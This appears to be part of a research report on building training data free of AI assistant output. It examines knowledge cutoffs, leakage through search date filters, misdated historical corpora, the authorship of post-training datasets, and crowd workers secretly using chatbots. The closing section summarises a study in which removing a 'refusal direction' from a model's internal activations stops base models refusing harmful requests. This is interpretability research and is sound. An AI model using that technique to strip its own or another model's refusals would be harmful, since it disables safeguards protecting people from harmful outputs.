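Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested whether language models had learned from text as recent as their developers claimed. They chose about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity, which is how badly it predicts a text. If p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text of N tokens is

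exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ)).

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models usually predict text from their training data well, so the month with the lowest average perplexity shows which Wikipedia versions a model learned best. That month is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

For models trained on the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia dump in that corpus. For RedPajama, an open copy of Meta's LLaMA, it was mid-2019, although the training data included a Wikipedia dump from March 2023. FalconRW's training data excluded every page on wikipedia.org, but the model still fitted versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020 best, because other websites had copies of them.

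The researchers searched the training data for near copies of the articles and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. They found that new crawls contain many old pages. A Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 often has versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, and over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data dated from before 2023. Programs that remove duplicates also miss copies with tiny differences, so old versions accumulate. FalconRW's data, for example, contains two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their reference numbers.

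These models' knowledge was therefore older than their stated cutoffs suggested. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) warns that such a model may present outdated facts as current. For someone who wants text from before ChatGPT, it is harmless if the data is older than the stated cutoff.

A corpus with an old effective cutoff can still contain new text. Up to a fifth of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from 2023, yet the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019. The test dates the bulk of the text, so a model could pass it even after training on millions of pages written since ChatGPT's release.

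### Search engines' date filters

Forecasting researchers have better evidence of errors in the other direction. They often test a program on questions whose answers are already known, using a search engine's date filter to keep the program from reading about the outcome. Paleka, Goel and colleagues showed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that these filters can fail. One search returned an article dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announcement of October 2024.

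El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return pages containing later information. They took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and set each question's opening day as the limit. For each question they collected about 100 pages through Google's "before:" filter, and did the same with DuckDuckGo's date filter. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged that 33.2% of Google's 38,879 pages and 34.5% of DuckDuckGo's 34,454 contained information from after the limit.

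| Year of the date limit | Google pages with later information | DuckDuckGo pages with later information |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

The rate is higher for earlier limits, probably because publishers have had longer to update the pages. Some pages were meant to change, such as a missile-tracking database that first appeared in 2017 and listed launches up to 2023. On others, only the material around the main text had changed. A 2016 article about North Korea contained nothing new, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Checking printed dates after the search would have missed one page that gave 2020 as the date of its last update but said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

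Two people also scored 134 documents for how much they gave away, and the judge gave the same score as they did 76% of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. The pages the judge scored highest seem to have been informative. On 93 questions from 2025, the researchers had the same model make forecasts and calculated its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages, no better than without any pages, and 0.108 with pages that strongly suggested or revealed the answer.

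The 2022 rate of almost one page in two does not mean that half of a date-filtered corpus would be new text. The searches were about unfolding events, and pages about those need more updating than a recipe or a poem. A single later sentence was enough for a page to count, and for a question that opened in March 2022, that sentence could still be older than ChatGPT. The test could also miss pages, because a chatbot can rewrite an old article without mentioning anything new, as happened with the posts on the refilled Apple blog.

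*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that adds three safeguards to the search engine's date filter. A language model discards results that contain later information, the system's other tools return only data from before the limit, and a block list excludes websites that publish the answers. The language model would catch the Finland page but probably not a chatbot's rewrite of a 2014 software review. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stored snapshots of the web instead, though they did not test them. Snapshots are better for an assistant-free corpus because they exclude later text whether or not it mentions later events.

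Even when every page is old, a date-filtered search can return a skewed sample. Paleka and colleagues searched for "October 7" with results limited to before 2022, and the top results seemed to reflect the importance the date gained when the Israel-Hamas conflict began in 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit returned largely ordinary results about the date. This bias makes a corpus less representative of what people were reading at the time, though it doesn't add assistant output.

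### Archived pages with parts from different days

A page in a web archive may look like a single old document even though the archive captured its parts on different days. When someone opens the page, the archive typically loads the copy of each part captured closest in time to the main page. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (Ainsworth, Nelson and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a weather page captured on 9 December 2004. Its 128 embedded parts included a logo captured 18 days earlier and an advertising image captured almost two months earlier.

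Their framework sorts the parts by whether each existed in its stored form when the archive captured the main page. Some parts certainly did and some certainly did not. For others it is possible, or there is too little information to tell. A historian who wants to know what visitors saw in 2004 has to worry about parts that are too old as well as too new. For a cutoff, only the parts that are too new matter. If an archive captured the main page on day c₀ and the embedded parts on days c₁ to cₖ, the latest possible date for everything on display is

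max(c₀, c₁, …, cₖ).

If the archive captured an article on 1 November 2022 and a separate file with readers' comments on 5 March 2023, the displayed page has a latest possible date of 5 March 2023, and ChatGPT could have written some of the comments. The simplest remedy is to take text only from the main file, which the archive stored in one piece. A researcher who needs the comments should keep them as a separate document with its own capture date. Advertising images don't matter because a text corpus leaves them out.

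### What models trained on old text know

Some researchers train models only on text from before a certain year, so that the models learn nothing about later events. If one of these models can describe such events, some of its training text was probably misdated. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The researchers used a program to find and remove documents containing phrases too modern for their supposed date. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The larger version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

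Levine and colleagues say that later text can get past a date limit through modern documents with wrong dates, or through new introductions and footnotes in old books. They also found that newer text-recognition programs, which are built on language models, tend to insert modern facts into transcriptions of old pages. They are developing better filters and their own text-recognition program.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made this kind of questioning quantitative. They trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, then asked it and several similar models about 1,744 historical events from Wikipedia's timelines. They used another language model to judge the answers. The table gives the share of answers that added correct information about the event, even if the year was missing or wrong.

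| Model | Text limit | Correct on events before the limit | Correct on events after the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, conversational version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

For talkie, 0.9% is about nine of 1,025 questions. Luo and colleagues' test did not include Ranke-4B, a family of models with date limits between 1913 and 1946.

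These percentages don't measure how much of each corpus is misdated. TimeCapsuleLLM gave no correct answers about later events, but it gave almost none about earlier events, so its corpus could still contain plenty of later text that the model is too weak to recall. Post-training can also add later knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern assistant, to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. The base version, without this training, got only 0.3% of the later events right, though it was also much worse on earlier ones.

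Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to specific volumes in their largest source. That source's catalogue can date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began, so volumes printed decades after 1913 had passed the date filter. The researchers had already removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and they plan to add a filter for such dates.

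Other groups have trained models with more recent limits, mainly to test financial predictions using models that don't know how markets moved. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text available at each date. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) extends the limit to post-training, so that example answers can't bring in later knowledge. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models with yearly limits from 2013 to 2024, and reports that perplexity tests confirm each model's knowledge stops at its limit.

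Such a test can confirm that a model hasn't learned much about later years, but it could easily miss a few thousand misdated pages. Yearly limits also don't line up with ChatGPT's release. If the 2022 limit falls at the end of December, it admits a month of ChatGPT text, and the 2021 model would be the last one with a limit before the release.

### Date errors in historical corpora

Searching the corpus gives a more useful failure rate than questioning the model. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected 298,102 Polish documents that library catalogues dated to between 1800 and 1918. He searched them for later vocabulary such as "gestapo", for modern copyright notices and for references to later years. He also checked the source of some files and found 13 scans from a collection that lends modern editions. The catalogue's date field had not flagged any of these scans.

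Kocur excluded 3,733 documents, containing 2.47% of the text. Of these, 418 were duplicates and 32 were empty, and at least 3,283, or 1.1% of the collection, looked too new. Some were probably false alarms, since a newspaper from 1908 can mention a loan that runs until 1968, and text-recognition software had turned the year 1289 in an encyclopedia into 1989. Kocur kept 249 documents whose late-looking dates seemed to be errors of that kind.

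The filters also missed some later text. After training his models, Kocur checked the catalogue of one source, a library of literary works, and found 90 documents that were certainly too new, mostly recent translations of older books. These make up 0.04% of the corpus, but the share could be as high as 0.38% if every work whose author or translator lived past 1918 is counted. Even so, the output of his largest model seemed to show no knowledge of later events. When prompted for the date the Berlin Wall fell, it gave 1896 and described a building collapse.

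Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had more trouble dating texts because old Chinese books in open collections have no publication dates. For a model limited to text from before 1840, Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. In a second attempt, Liu used a language model to classify 9,643 books based on their title, category, length and opening characters. The model labeled 409 of them (4.2%) as later works or modern critical editions and could not date another 825.

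Liu removed all of these, deleted paragraphs with known signs of later writing, and then searched for signs that the cleaning rules had not used. At least four late books remained, making up 0.05% of the text, and one old medical book still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Liu writes that "none of our probes exposes the audited contamination", although tests did show that the model predicted later history less well. A model can therefore behave as if its corpus ended at the cutoff even when the corpus contains later text.

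Official records can have wrong dates too. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a collection of Federal Reserve documents in which 28 files of meeting minutes carried the date of an earlier conference call, 3 to 66 days before the minutes were published. The remedy was to use the Federal Reserve's own index of release dates and drop any file not in it. An error of 66 days would make a text from early February 2023 appear to predate ChatGPT's release.

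### How much AI text date leakage could add

Date leakage can put more AI text into a corpus than the models that existed before ChatGPT did. Let ℓ be the share of documents written after the release, a the share of those that contain AI text, and b the share of the genuinely old documents that do. The share of the whole corpus with AI text is then

A = ℓ × a + (1 − ℓ) × b.

Suppose that ℓ is 1%, close to the share of suspect documents in Kocur's collection. If a is 35%, Pew Research Center's figure for pages dated after the release, and b is zero, then

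A = 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.35%.

In a collection the size of an average Common Crawl snapshot, that share would be about 5.6 million documents. The share is also roughly ten times 0.036%, the upper limit calculated earlier for machine-written pages from 2019 to 2021, assuming the detector misses none. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Share written after the release (ℓ) | Basis for the rate | Share with AI text (A) | Documents in 1.59 billion |
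|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | Later text left in the Polish corpus, lower estimate | 0.014% | 220,000 |
| 0.38% | Later text left in the Polish corpus, upper estimate | 0.13% | 2.1 million |
| 1% | Assumed | 0.35% | 5.6 million |
| 4.2% | Chinese books judged late or modern editions | 1.5% | 23 million |

The rates from old books only illustrate the possible range, since a web corpus has different date errors. The Polish rates are shares of the text rather than of documents. The rates from the search-engine test don't belong in the table, because an old page with one updated line was not written after the release.

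The 35% figure is the least certain part of the calculation. It comes only from pages with a publication date in their code, which are not a random sample of the web. It is the rate at which a detector flagged pages, not corrected for the detector's errors. It also describes pages online in July 2026, so it is likely too high for a corpus collected in early 2023, when far fewer pages contained AI text.

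Misdated pages may also differ from pages with correct dates. If most of them were AI rewrites with false dates, like those on the Apple blog, a could be close to 100% and A close to 1%. If most were human-written articles with the wrong year in the catalogue, A could be far below 0.35%. With b at zero, A cannot exceed ℓ, so reducing date errors lowers the maximum possible A whatever the value of a.

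The earlier example for the study of post-training was one page with assistant output in every ten thousand. If a is 35%, leakage alone would reach that level if one document in 3,500 was written after the release. A researcher could rule this out with 95% confidence by checking the dates of about 12,900 randomly chosen documents and finding none written after the release, by the same calculation as for the detectors. A corpus selected by capture date doesn't need this check.

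## Who wrote the responses in instruction and preference datasets

Even a correct date is little help with the datasets that developers use for post-training. An instruction dataset pairs prompts (requests) with example responses, and a preference dataset contains several responses to each prompt with a judgement of which is better. The prompt, response and judgement in a single record can each have a different author, and any of these authors may be a language model. In some well-known datasets, models wrote all the responses before ChatGPT existed.

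How a developer uses a record determines which of its authors matters most. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe two standard methods in *OpenAssistant Conversations* and apply them to their own dataset. In one, supervised fine-tuning, the model reads the prompt but learns to predict only the tokens of the response. The model therefore imitates an AI-written response directly, while an AI-written prompt affects it indirectly at most.

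Preference data usually goes into a reward model, like the one OpenAI trained for InstructGPT, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If the judge preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have the same score and 0.13 when the preferred one is two points ahead, so training pushes the scores apart in the direction the judge chose. If a language model made the judgement, the reward model learns that model's preferences, even if people wrote both answers. If an assistant wrote both answers and a person judged them, the reward model learns which assistant answers people like, but gets no example of how a person would have answered.

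### Model responses from before ChatGPT

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) introduced the work behind HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. It came out seven months before ChatGPT. A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes each record as a prompt, two model-generated responses, and a label from a crowd worker (someone who does small paid tasks online) for the more helpful or more harmless response. Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, and for the harmlessness data it asked workers to write prompts likely to draw harmful answers.

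This invented example shows who wrote each part of a record. Suppose a worker asked how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and the model advised hardening the wax with ice and scraping it off. When the worker replied that the wax had left a red stain, the model offered two answers, one recommending rubbing alcohol and the other hot water, and the worker picked the first. The record would store the conversation twice, once with each final answer, and mark the version with rubbing alcohol as chosen.

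In this example, a worker wrote two short messages and chose between two final answers. The model wrote both of those answers and the earlier advice about ice. Deleting the rejected answer would still leave two of the model's three answers in the data. Only the worker's messages are assistant-free, and the second responds to something the model wrote.

Every response in HH-RLHF is assistant output, even though all of them predate the 30 November 2022 cutoff. The responses came from more than one model. Bai and colleagues experimented with updating their models about once a week on fresh feedback, so some of the models had already learned from workers' earlier choices.

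OpenAI had published two preference datasets of this kind before that. For the first, in 2020, hired labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI's models wrote most of the summaries, and some were the posters' own. It is debatable whether the machine-written ones count as assistant output, because OpenAI had trained those models only to summarise. The second came from WebGPT, which OpenAI presented in December 2021. WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 trained to search the web and answer questions with references. Reddit users had asked most of the questions, and labellers judged pairs of answers written by WebGPT, which are clearly assistant output.

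These datasets are also a risk for people who build training corpora for base models. A researcher who supplements old web pages with public datasets from before ChatGPT could add a large amount of assistant output at once.

### Human answers from older tasks and forums

Two other early collections, Super-NaturalInstructions (2022) and P3, the Public Pool of Prompts (2021), turn older research datasets into requests. Contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions wrote a description of each task, while contributors to P3 wrote templates, sentences with gaps that software fills from the older dataset. A template might turn a film review into the request "Is this review positive or negative?", with the response "Positive". The reviewer, the template writer and the person who first labelled the review all contributed to that record, but none of them was helping a person who had asked for something.

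These collections are only as free of assistant output as the datasets behind them, which a researcher would need to check one by one. They also have serious gaps as examples of helpful answers. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares lengths across the 1,000 example answers it assembled from several sources, including 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. Those 50 averaged 92 tokens, compared with 334 for answers the researchers wrote themselves and about 525 for answers from the Stack Exchange sites. The researchers chose the 50 from tasks that call for some writing, such as summarising and paraphrasing, whereas responses to classification tasks are typically a word or two.

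Template-built records also seldom show an assistant asking what the user meant, admitting doubt, handling a follow-up question or declining a request, which limits what researchers can learn from them about post-training. If a base model fine-tuned only on P3 never refuses politely, that may be because it learned from P3 to answer in one word, regardless of what it had learned about refusals in pretraining.

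Forum answers come closer to what an assistant does, because they respond to questions that someone wanted answered. ELI5, a dataset from 2019, contains questions and answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. But Zhou and colleagues found that Reddit users often give witty or sarcastic comments more votes than informative ones. The only Reddit data they used for training was 150 prompts and responses that they picked by hand from a creative writing forum.

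The LIMA researchers trusted Stack Exchange enough to select its answers automatically. Answers needed a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters. The researchers removed any that used the first person or referred to other answers, because they wanted the style of a helpful AI assistant. In articles from the how-to site wikiHow, they changed the usual opening "This article" to "The following answer". People wrote these texts, but the researchers selected and edited them to resemble an assistant's answers, so a model trained on them could acquire some of an assistant's manner without training on any assistant output.

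Votes can also provide the judgement in a preference dataset. Stanford Human Preferences pairs two Reddit answers to the same question and treats the one with more votes as better. Other researchers have built similar datasets from Stack Exchange scores. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives a prompt for predicting the Reddit votes with a language model, which includes a reminder that people often upvote answers for being helpful and relevant or for being interesting and entertaining. A reward model trained on such votes may therefore learn to favour entertaining answers, such as jokes.

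Someone can vote in 2024 for an answer from 2015, so a recent copy of the scores may partly reflect the preferences of readers who were used to ChatGPT. The answers themselves can still be assistant-free if they were last edited before ChatGPT's release.

### Datasets with rules against AI

After ChatGPT's release, several organisations set out to collect new example answers from people. Databricks, a software company, asked its employees to write them, producing Dolly 15k, a set of 15,015 records. The company had a commercial reason to avoid AI text. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), it had trained the first version of its Dolly model on ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use to train competing models. That version therefore could not be used commercially.

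Databricks says its employees wrote the dataset in March and April 2023, when any of them could have used ChatGPT. In its description of the dataset, the company reports that it explicitly told contributors not to use generative AI for either the instructions or the responses. It also told them not to take anything from the web, except from Wikipedia for certain categories. Halfway through, the company began letting employees answer one another's questions, so the prompt and the response in a record may come from different people. Some records also include a passage written by Wikipedia volunteers.

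Databricks describes no check on whether employees followed its instructions. It kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish the task, "possibly at the cost of rigorous compliance", and warned users "Caveat emptor." Tech Brew reports that management also "gamified" the work to encourage contributions. An employee who wanted to submit many records quickly had a reason to use ChatGPT, though doing so on a company project against explicit instructions was risky.

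OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, documented its checks more fully. More than 13,500 people wrote prompts and replies on its website and ranked one another's replies. In its guidelines, the project told them not to copy text from other sources without editing it, and added in bold that this included ChatGPT. Taken literally, the rule allowed a volunteer to paste in a ChatGPT answer and change a few words.

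Kilcher and colleagues banned users they caught posting ChatGPT answers and deleted those users' contributions. They also removed messages containing giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model" and encouraged volunteers to vote down generic replies. They acknowledge that these measures could not remove all the ChatGPT text. A small number of volunteers wrote much of the dataset, so one undetected rule-breaker could have contributed a lot of it.

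The dataset has 161,443 messages, of which 152,867 came from human users and 8,576 (5.3%) were text the team knew to be synthetic. A researcher who wants assistant-free text would need to remove the synthetic messages, but ChatGPT may still have written some of the messages that humans submitted.

OpenAssistant's guidelines also made human replies resemble ChatGPT's. Volunteers playing the assistant were supposed to be polite, format long answers with lists, present at least two common viewpoints when asked for an opinion, and warn users on risky topics that a language model can be wrong. One of the phrases the team searched for closely resembles what a careful volunteer might have written in such a warning, so the team could have deleted some human replies while missing ChatGPT answers without the phrase.

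Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes 10,000 instructions and answers by "skilled human annotators". In one record, the opening instruction describes Bunny, a timid chatbot that stutters, and Bunny answers a question about the founder of Coca-Cola with "D-don't quote me on this". According to Hugging Face, a person wrote both Bunny's replies and the user's questions. In HH-RLHF, a person wrote only the user's side. Records in the two datasets look alike, so their layout doesn't show who wrote the replies.

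Hugging Face presents No Robots as a dataset that "wasn't generated by GPTs", but the dataset card gives no evidence for the claim. Its fields for the collection process and the annotators still contain the placeholder "More Information Needed", and it gives no collection date. The file history of *no_robots* shows edits to the card on 10 November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The annotators may have worked under a strict rule with careful checks, but the card documents neither.

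Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of LIMA's 1,000 training answers themselves, which is unusually direct evidence of who wrote them. They mention no date limit or rule about AI in selecting the forum answers and wikiHow articles. They published in May 2023, so some of that text could have been only a few months old, and anyone can edit an old wikiHow article. In 13 of the examples, the answer Zhou and colleagues wrote partly or fully declines the request, so a researcher who wants examples without refusals would also need to remove those.

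| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Judgements | Date | Rule on AI use and any check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | Anthropic's models | Crowd workers | Published 2022 | Model responses by design |
| OpenAI's summary comparisons | Reddit users' posts | Mostly OpenAI's models | Hired labellers | Published 2020 | Model responses by design |
| WebGPT comparisons | Mostly Reddit users | WebGPT | Hired labellers | Published 2021 | Model responses by design |
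| Super-NaturalInstructions | Contributors, with text from older datasets | Older datasets | None | Published 2022 | Depends on the older datasets |
| P3 | Template writers, with text from older datasets | Older datasets | None | Published 2021 | Depends on the older datasets |
| ELI5 | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit voters | Published 2019 | None needed; older than instruction-trained models |
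| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit voters | Each comment has its own date | Depends on each comment's date |
| Stack Exchange preferences | Site users | Site users | Site voters | Each post has its own dates | Depends on each post's last edit |
| Dolly 15k | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | None | Written March and April 2023 | Generative AI forbidden; no documented check |
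| OpenAssistant | Volunteers; some synthetic messages | Volunteers; some synthetic messages | Volunteers | Published 2023 | No unedited pasting; bans, deletions and phrase searches |
| No Robots | Annotators | Annotators | None | Online by November 2023 | No documented rule or check |
| LIMA | Website users and the researchers | Website users and the researchers | Site votes and the researchers' selection | Published 2023 | No stated rule; the researchers wrote 200 answers |

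### Crowd workers' use of language models

How much we can trust an unchecked rule depends on how often people use language models for such work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first well-known estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They didn't mention AI. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

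General-purpose detectors were too inaccurate to use. GPTZero recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. So they trained their own detector on human summaries from a 2019 study and on ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. In tests it was right 99% of the time. It rated 21 of the 46 summaries being checked (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic. When the researchers required a probability of 98%, the count fell to 15 (33%).

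Records of the workers' keystrokes supported the result. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the summaries. The detector, which had no access to the keystrokes, classified the other five, which had no pasted text, as human at the stricter threshold. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the original abstract, it classified ten as synthetic, which suggests that the workers had pasted in a chatbot's answer.

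The sample was very small, and the 95% interval for the higher estimate runs from 31% to 61%. Summarising is also a task that chatbots do well and people find tedious, so the estimate can't be carried over to tasks like ranking two answers or describing one's own childhood.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, tested whether rules reduce language model use. It gave the same kind of task to workers on Prolific, a platform for academic studies. With no instruction about AI, about a third of 168 workers used a language model. On 23 July 2023 the researchers then divided 720 workers among nine conditions. They asked some workers directly not to use language models, asked others to write "in your own words", and made no request of the rest. They also made copying harder for some workers by showing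 the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives their detector's estimates of the share of AI-assisted summaries.

| Request to workers | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| To use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Not to use language models | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request without an obstacle, which is closest to the rule for Dolly 15k, reduced the estimated share of AI-assisted responses from 27.6% to 24.0%, well within the margin of error. Averaged over all three columns, the direct request reduced it from 24.4% to 18.6%. If Databricks employees had behaved like these Prolific workers, about 3,600 of the 15,015 responses would be AI-assisted. The employees probably used AI less, since they answered to an employer and many of their tasks were short, but nobody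 has published a measurement for them.

Asking workers afterwards whether they used a language model is a poor check. The researchers identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used one, because they finished impossibly fast or their text contained leftovers from the ChatGPT website, but only 11 admitted it.

Quality checks can favour AI text. The summaries that the detector classified as synthetic kept 40.1% of the important keywords from the abstracts, compared with 31.2% for those it classified as human. A project that rewards the best answers, as OpenAssistant did with points and leaderboards, may therefore reward contributors who break the rule. Workers who were directly asked not to use AI also wrote summaries with fewer of the keywords, even when counting only the summaries classified as human.

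Disabling copying on a website can also deprive researchers of a clue that text is synthetic. In the first Prolific study, the detector classified 55% of summaries as synthetic when the worker had copied text, but only 9% when the worker had not. Even when copying is disabled, a determined worker can still retype an answer from another screen.

More recent results differ greatly between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a five-minute survey run on both Prolific and MTurk, open only to people in the United States with approval rates above 98%. The researchers flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of 49 MTurk participants for using a language model. About 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together. The task and detection method differed from those used in 2023, so these figures don't show a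 trend. But given the gap between platforms, "written by crowd workers" is not a useful guarantee unless the researcher names the platform.

Many researchers may not notice when crowd workers submit AI-generated answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some AI-generated answers. The most common clue was an AI-like writing style, which 63.6% of the 44 mentioned. More than a third of the 44 had rejected submissions, and as many had blocked workers. If they relied on style alone, they probably turned away some people who had written their own answers.

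Chatbot use is harder to detect in preference judgements than in prose, because a vote for one answer leaves no writing to examine. Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers and GPT-4 to compare the same pairs of answers. In a sample of 50 comparisons, crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time, counting half a point when only one judge called a tie. The difference is so small that a worker's choices would hardly reveal that they had passed the task to a chatbot.

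### Old text or supervised writing

These results can support the argument that only old data is trustworthy. An archived copy can prove that an answer existed before ChatGPT, but there is no such proof that an employee kept a promise in April 2023. On Prolific, the best combination of rules and obstacles still left AI assistance in 15.8% of summaries, or 1,580 in a dataset of 10,000. The highest upper limit calculated earlier for machine-written web pages from 2019 to 2021 was 0.36%, assuming that the detector misses nine-tenths of them. At that rate, 36 of 10,000 old forum answers would be machine-written.

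By 2023, many contributors had used ChatGPT. Databricks wanted its dataset to give models the "magical interactivity of ChatGPT", and both Databricks and Hugging Face based their categories on those in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. An employee who wrote every word of an answer might still have imitated a chatbot's tone or layout. That answer is assistant-free by definition, but a researcher couldn't use it to show that people would have written this way without ChatGPT. They would need older text for that, such as a Stack Exchange answer from 2015.

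Prolific workers wrote at home, unobserved, and could open a chatbot in another browser tab. A project could instead supervise its writers by having them work in a room, on computers without internet access, and recording their screens. Its staff would then know who wrote each answer, whereas the author of a forum post from before ChatGPT may be unknown and may have used GPT-3. HH-RLHF is a clearer example of what a date cutoff can miss, because it predates ChatGPT and models wrote all its responses.

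A supervised project could also put an upper limit on how often its writers used AI despite the supervision. If it checked the recordings for 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found no use of AI, the method used earlier for detectors would give an upper limit of about 0.37%, almost the same as the 0.36% for the old web. To match the lower limit of 0.036%, it would need to check about 10,250 answers, slightly more than No Robots contains. That is a lot of video, but instruction datasets are small enough for a project to record everything.

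No dataset collected after ChatGPT's release documents this kind of supervision. On the published evidence, old forum answers are therefore the safer source of assistant-free responses, and LIMA's 200 researcher-written answers are probably the most credible of the newer ones. Old forums rarely contain some kinds of answer, such as patient exchanges over several messages or polite refusals. A researcher who needs these would do better to pay for supervised writing than to rely on a dataset's name.

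Preference data poses an extra difficulty because developers usually want judgements of their own model's answers. Kilcher and colleagues trained their reward models on rankings of replies written mostly by people. Reinforcement learning then improved their models less consistently than it had improved InstructGPT, whose reward model was trained on rankings of the model's own answers. They suspect that this difference in training data is part of the reason.

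A researcher can follow OpenAI's method without using anyone else's assistant. They would train a base model on assistant-free text, fine-tune it on human answers, and have supervised people rank its answers. The ranked answers would be assistant output by this report's definition, but they would contain only habits the model acquired in its own training, whereas the answers in HH-RLHF would bring in the habits of Anthropic's models.

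## How models trained on pre-ChatGPT text behave

A base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT can still refuse requests. A clean cutoff therefore won't give a researcher a base model without assistant-like habits, but it does rule out ChatGPT as the source of those habits. Comparisons of older and newer base models suggest that assistant output in a corpus may affect the results of post-training. But the models also differ in size, training data and filtering, so the comparisons can't establish that assistant output has this effect.

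### Refusals in early base models

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. They formatted each prompt as a conversation that ended with a label for the assistant's turn. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests.

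Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were trained after ChatGPT's release and could have learned to refuse from its output. The third was the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model. Its web text all dates from before November 2022, yet it still refused about half of the harmful requests. In the notation used earlier, R(C, 0) can be well above zero even if C contains no ChatGPT text.

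LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralistic. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, which probably explains the difference.

The researchers also looked for a "refusal direction" inside each model. They recorded the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on 32 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. In Qwen and Gemma, removing this direction stopped the base model from refusing. A direction taken from the chat version also worked in the base model, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. In LLaMA, removing the direction did not stop the base model's refusals. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal",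 a reply saying that the model doesn't understand or can't help.

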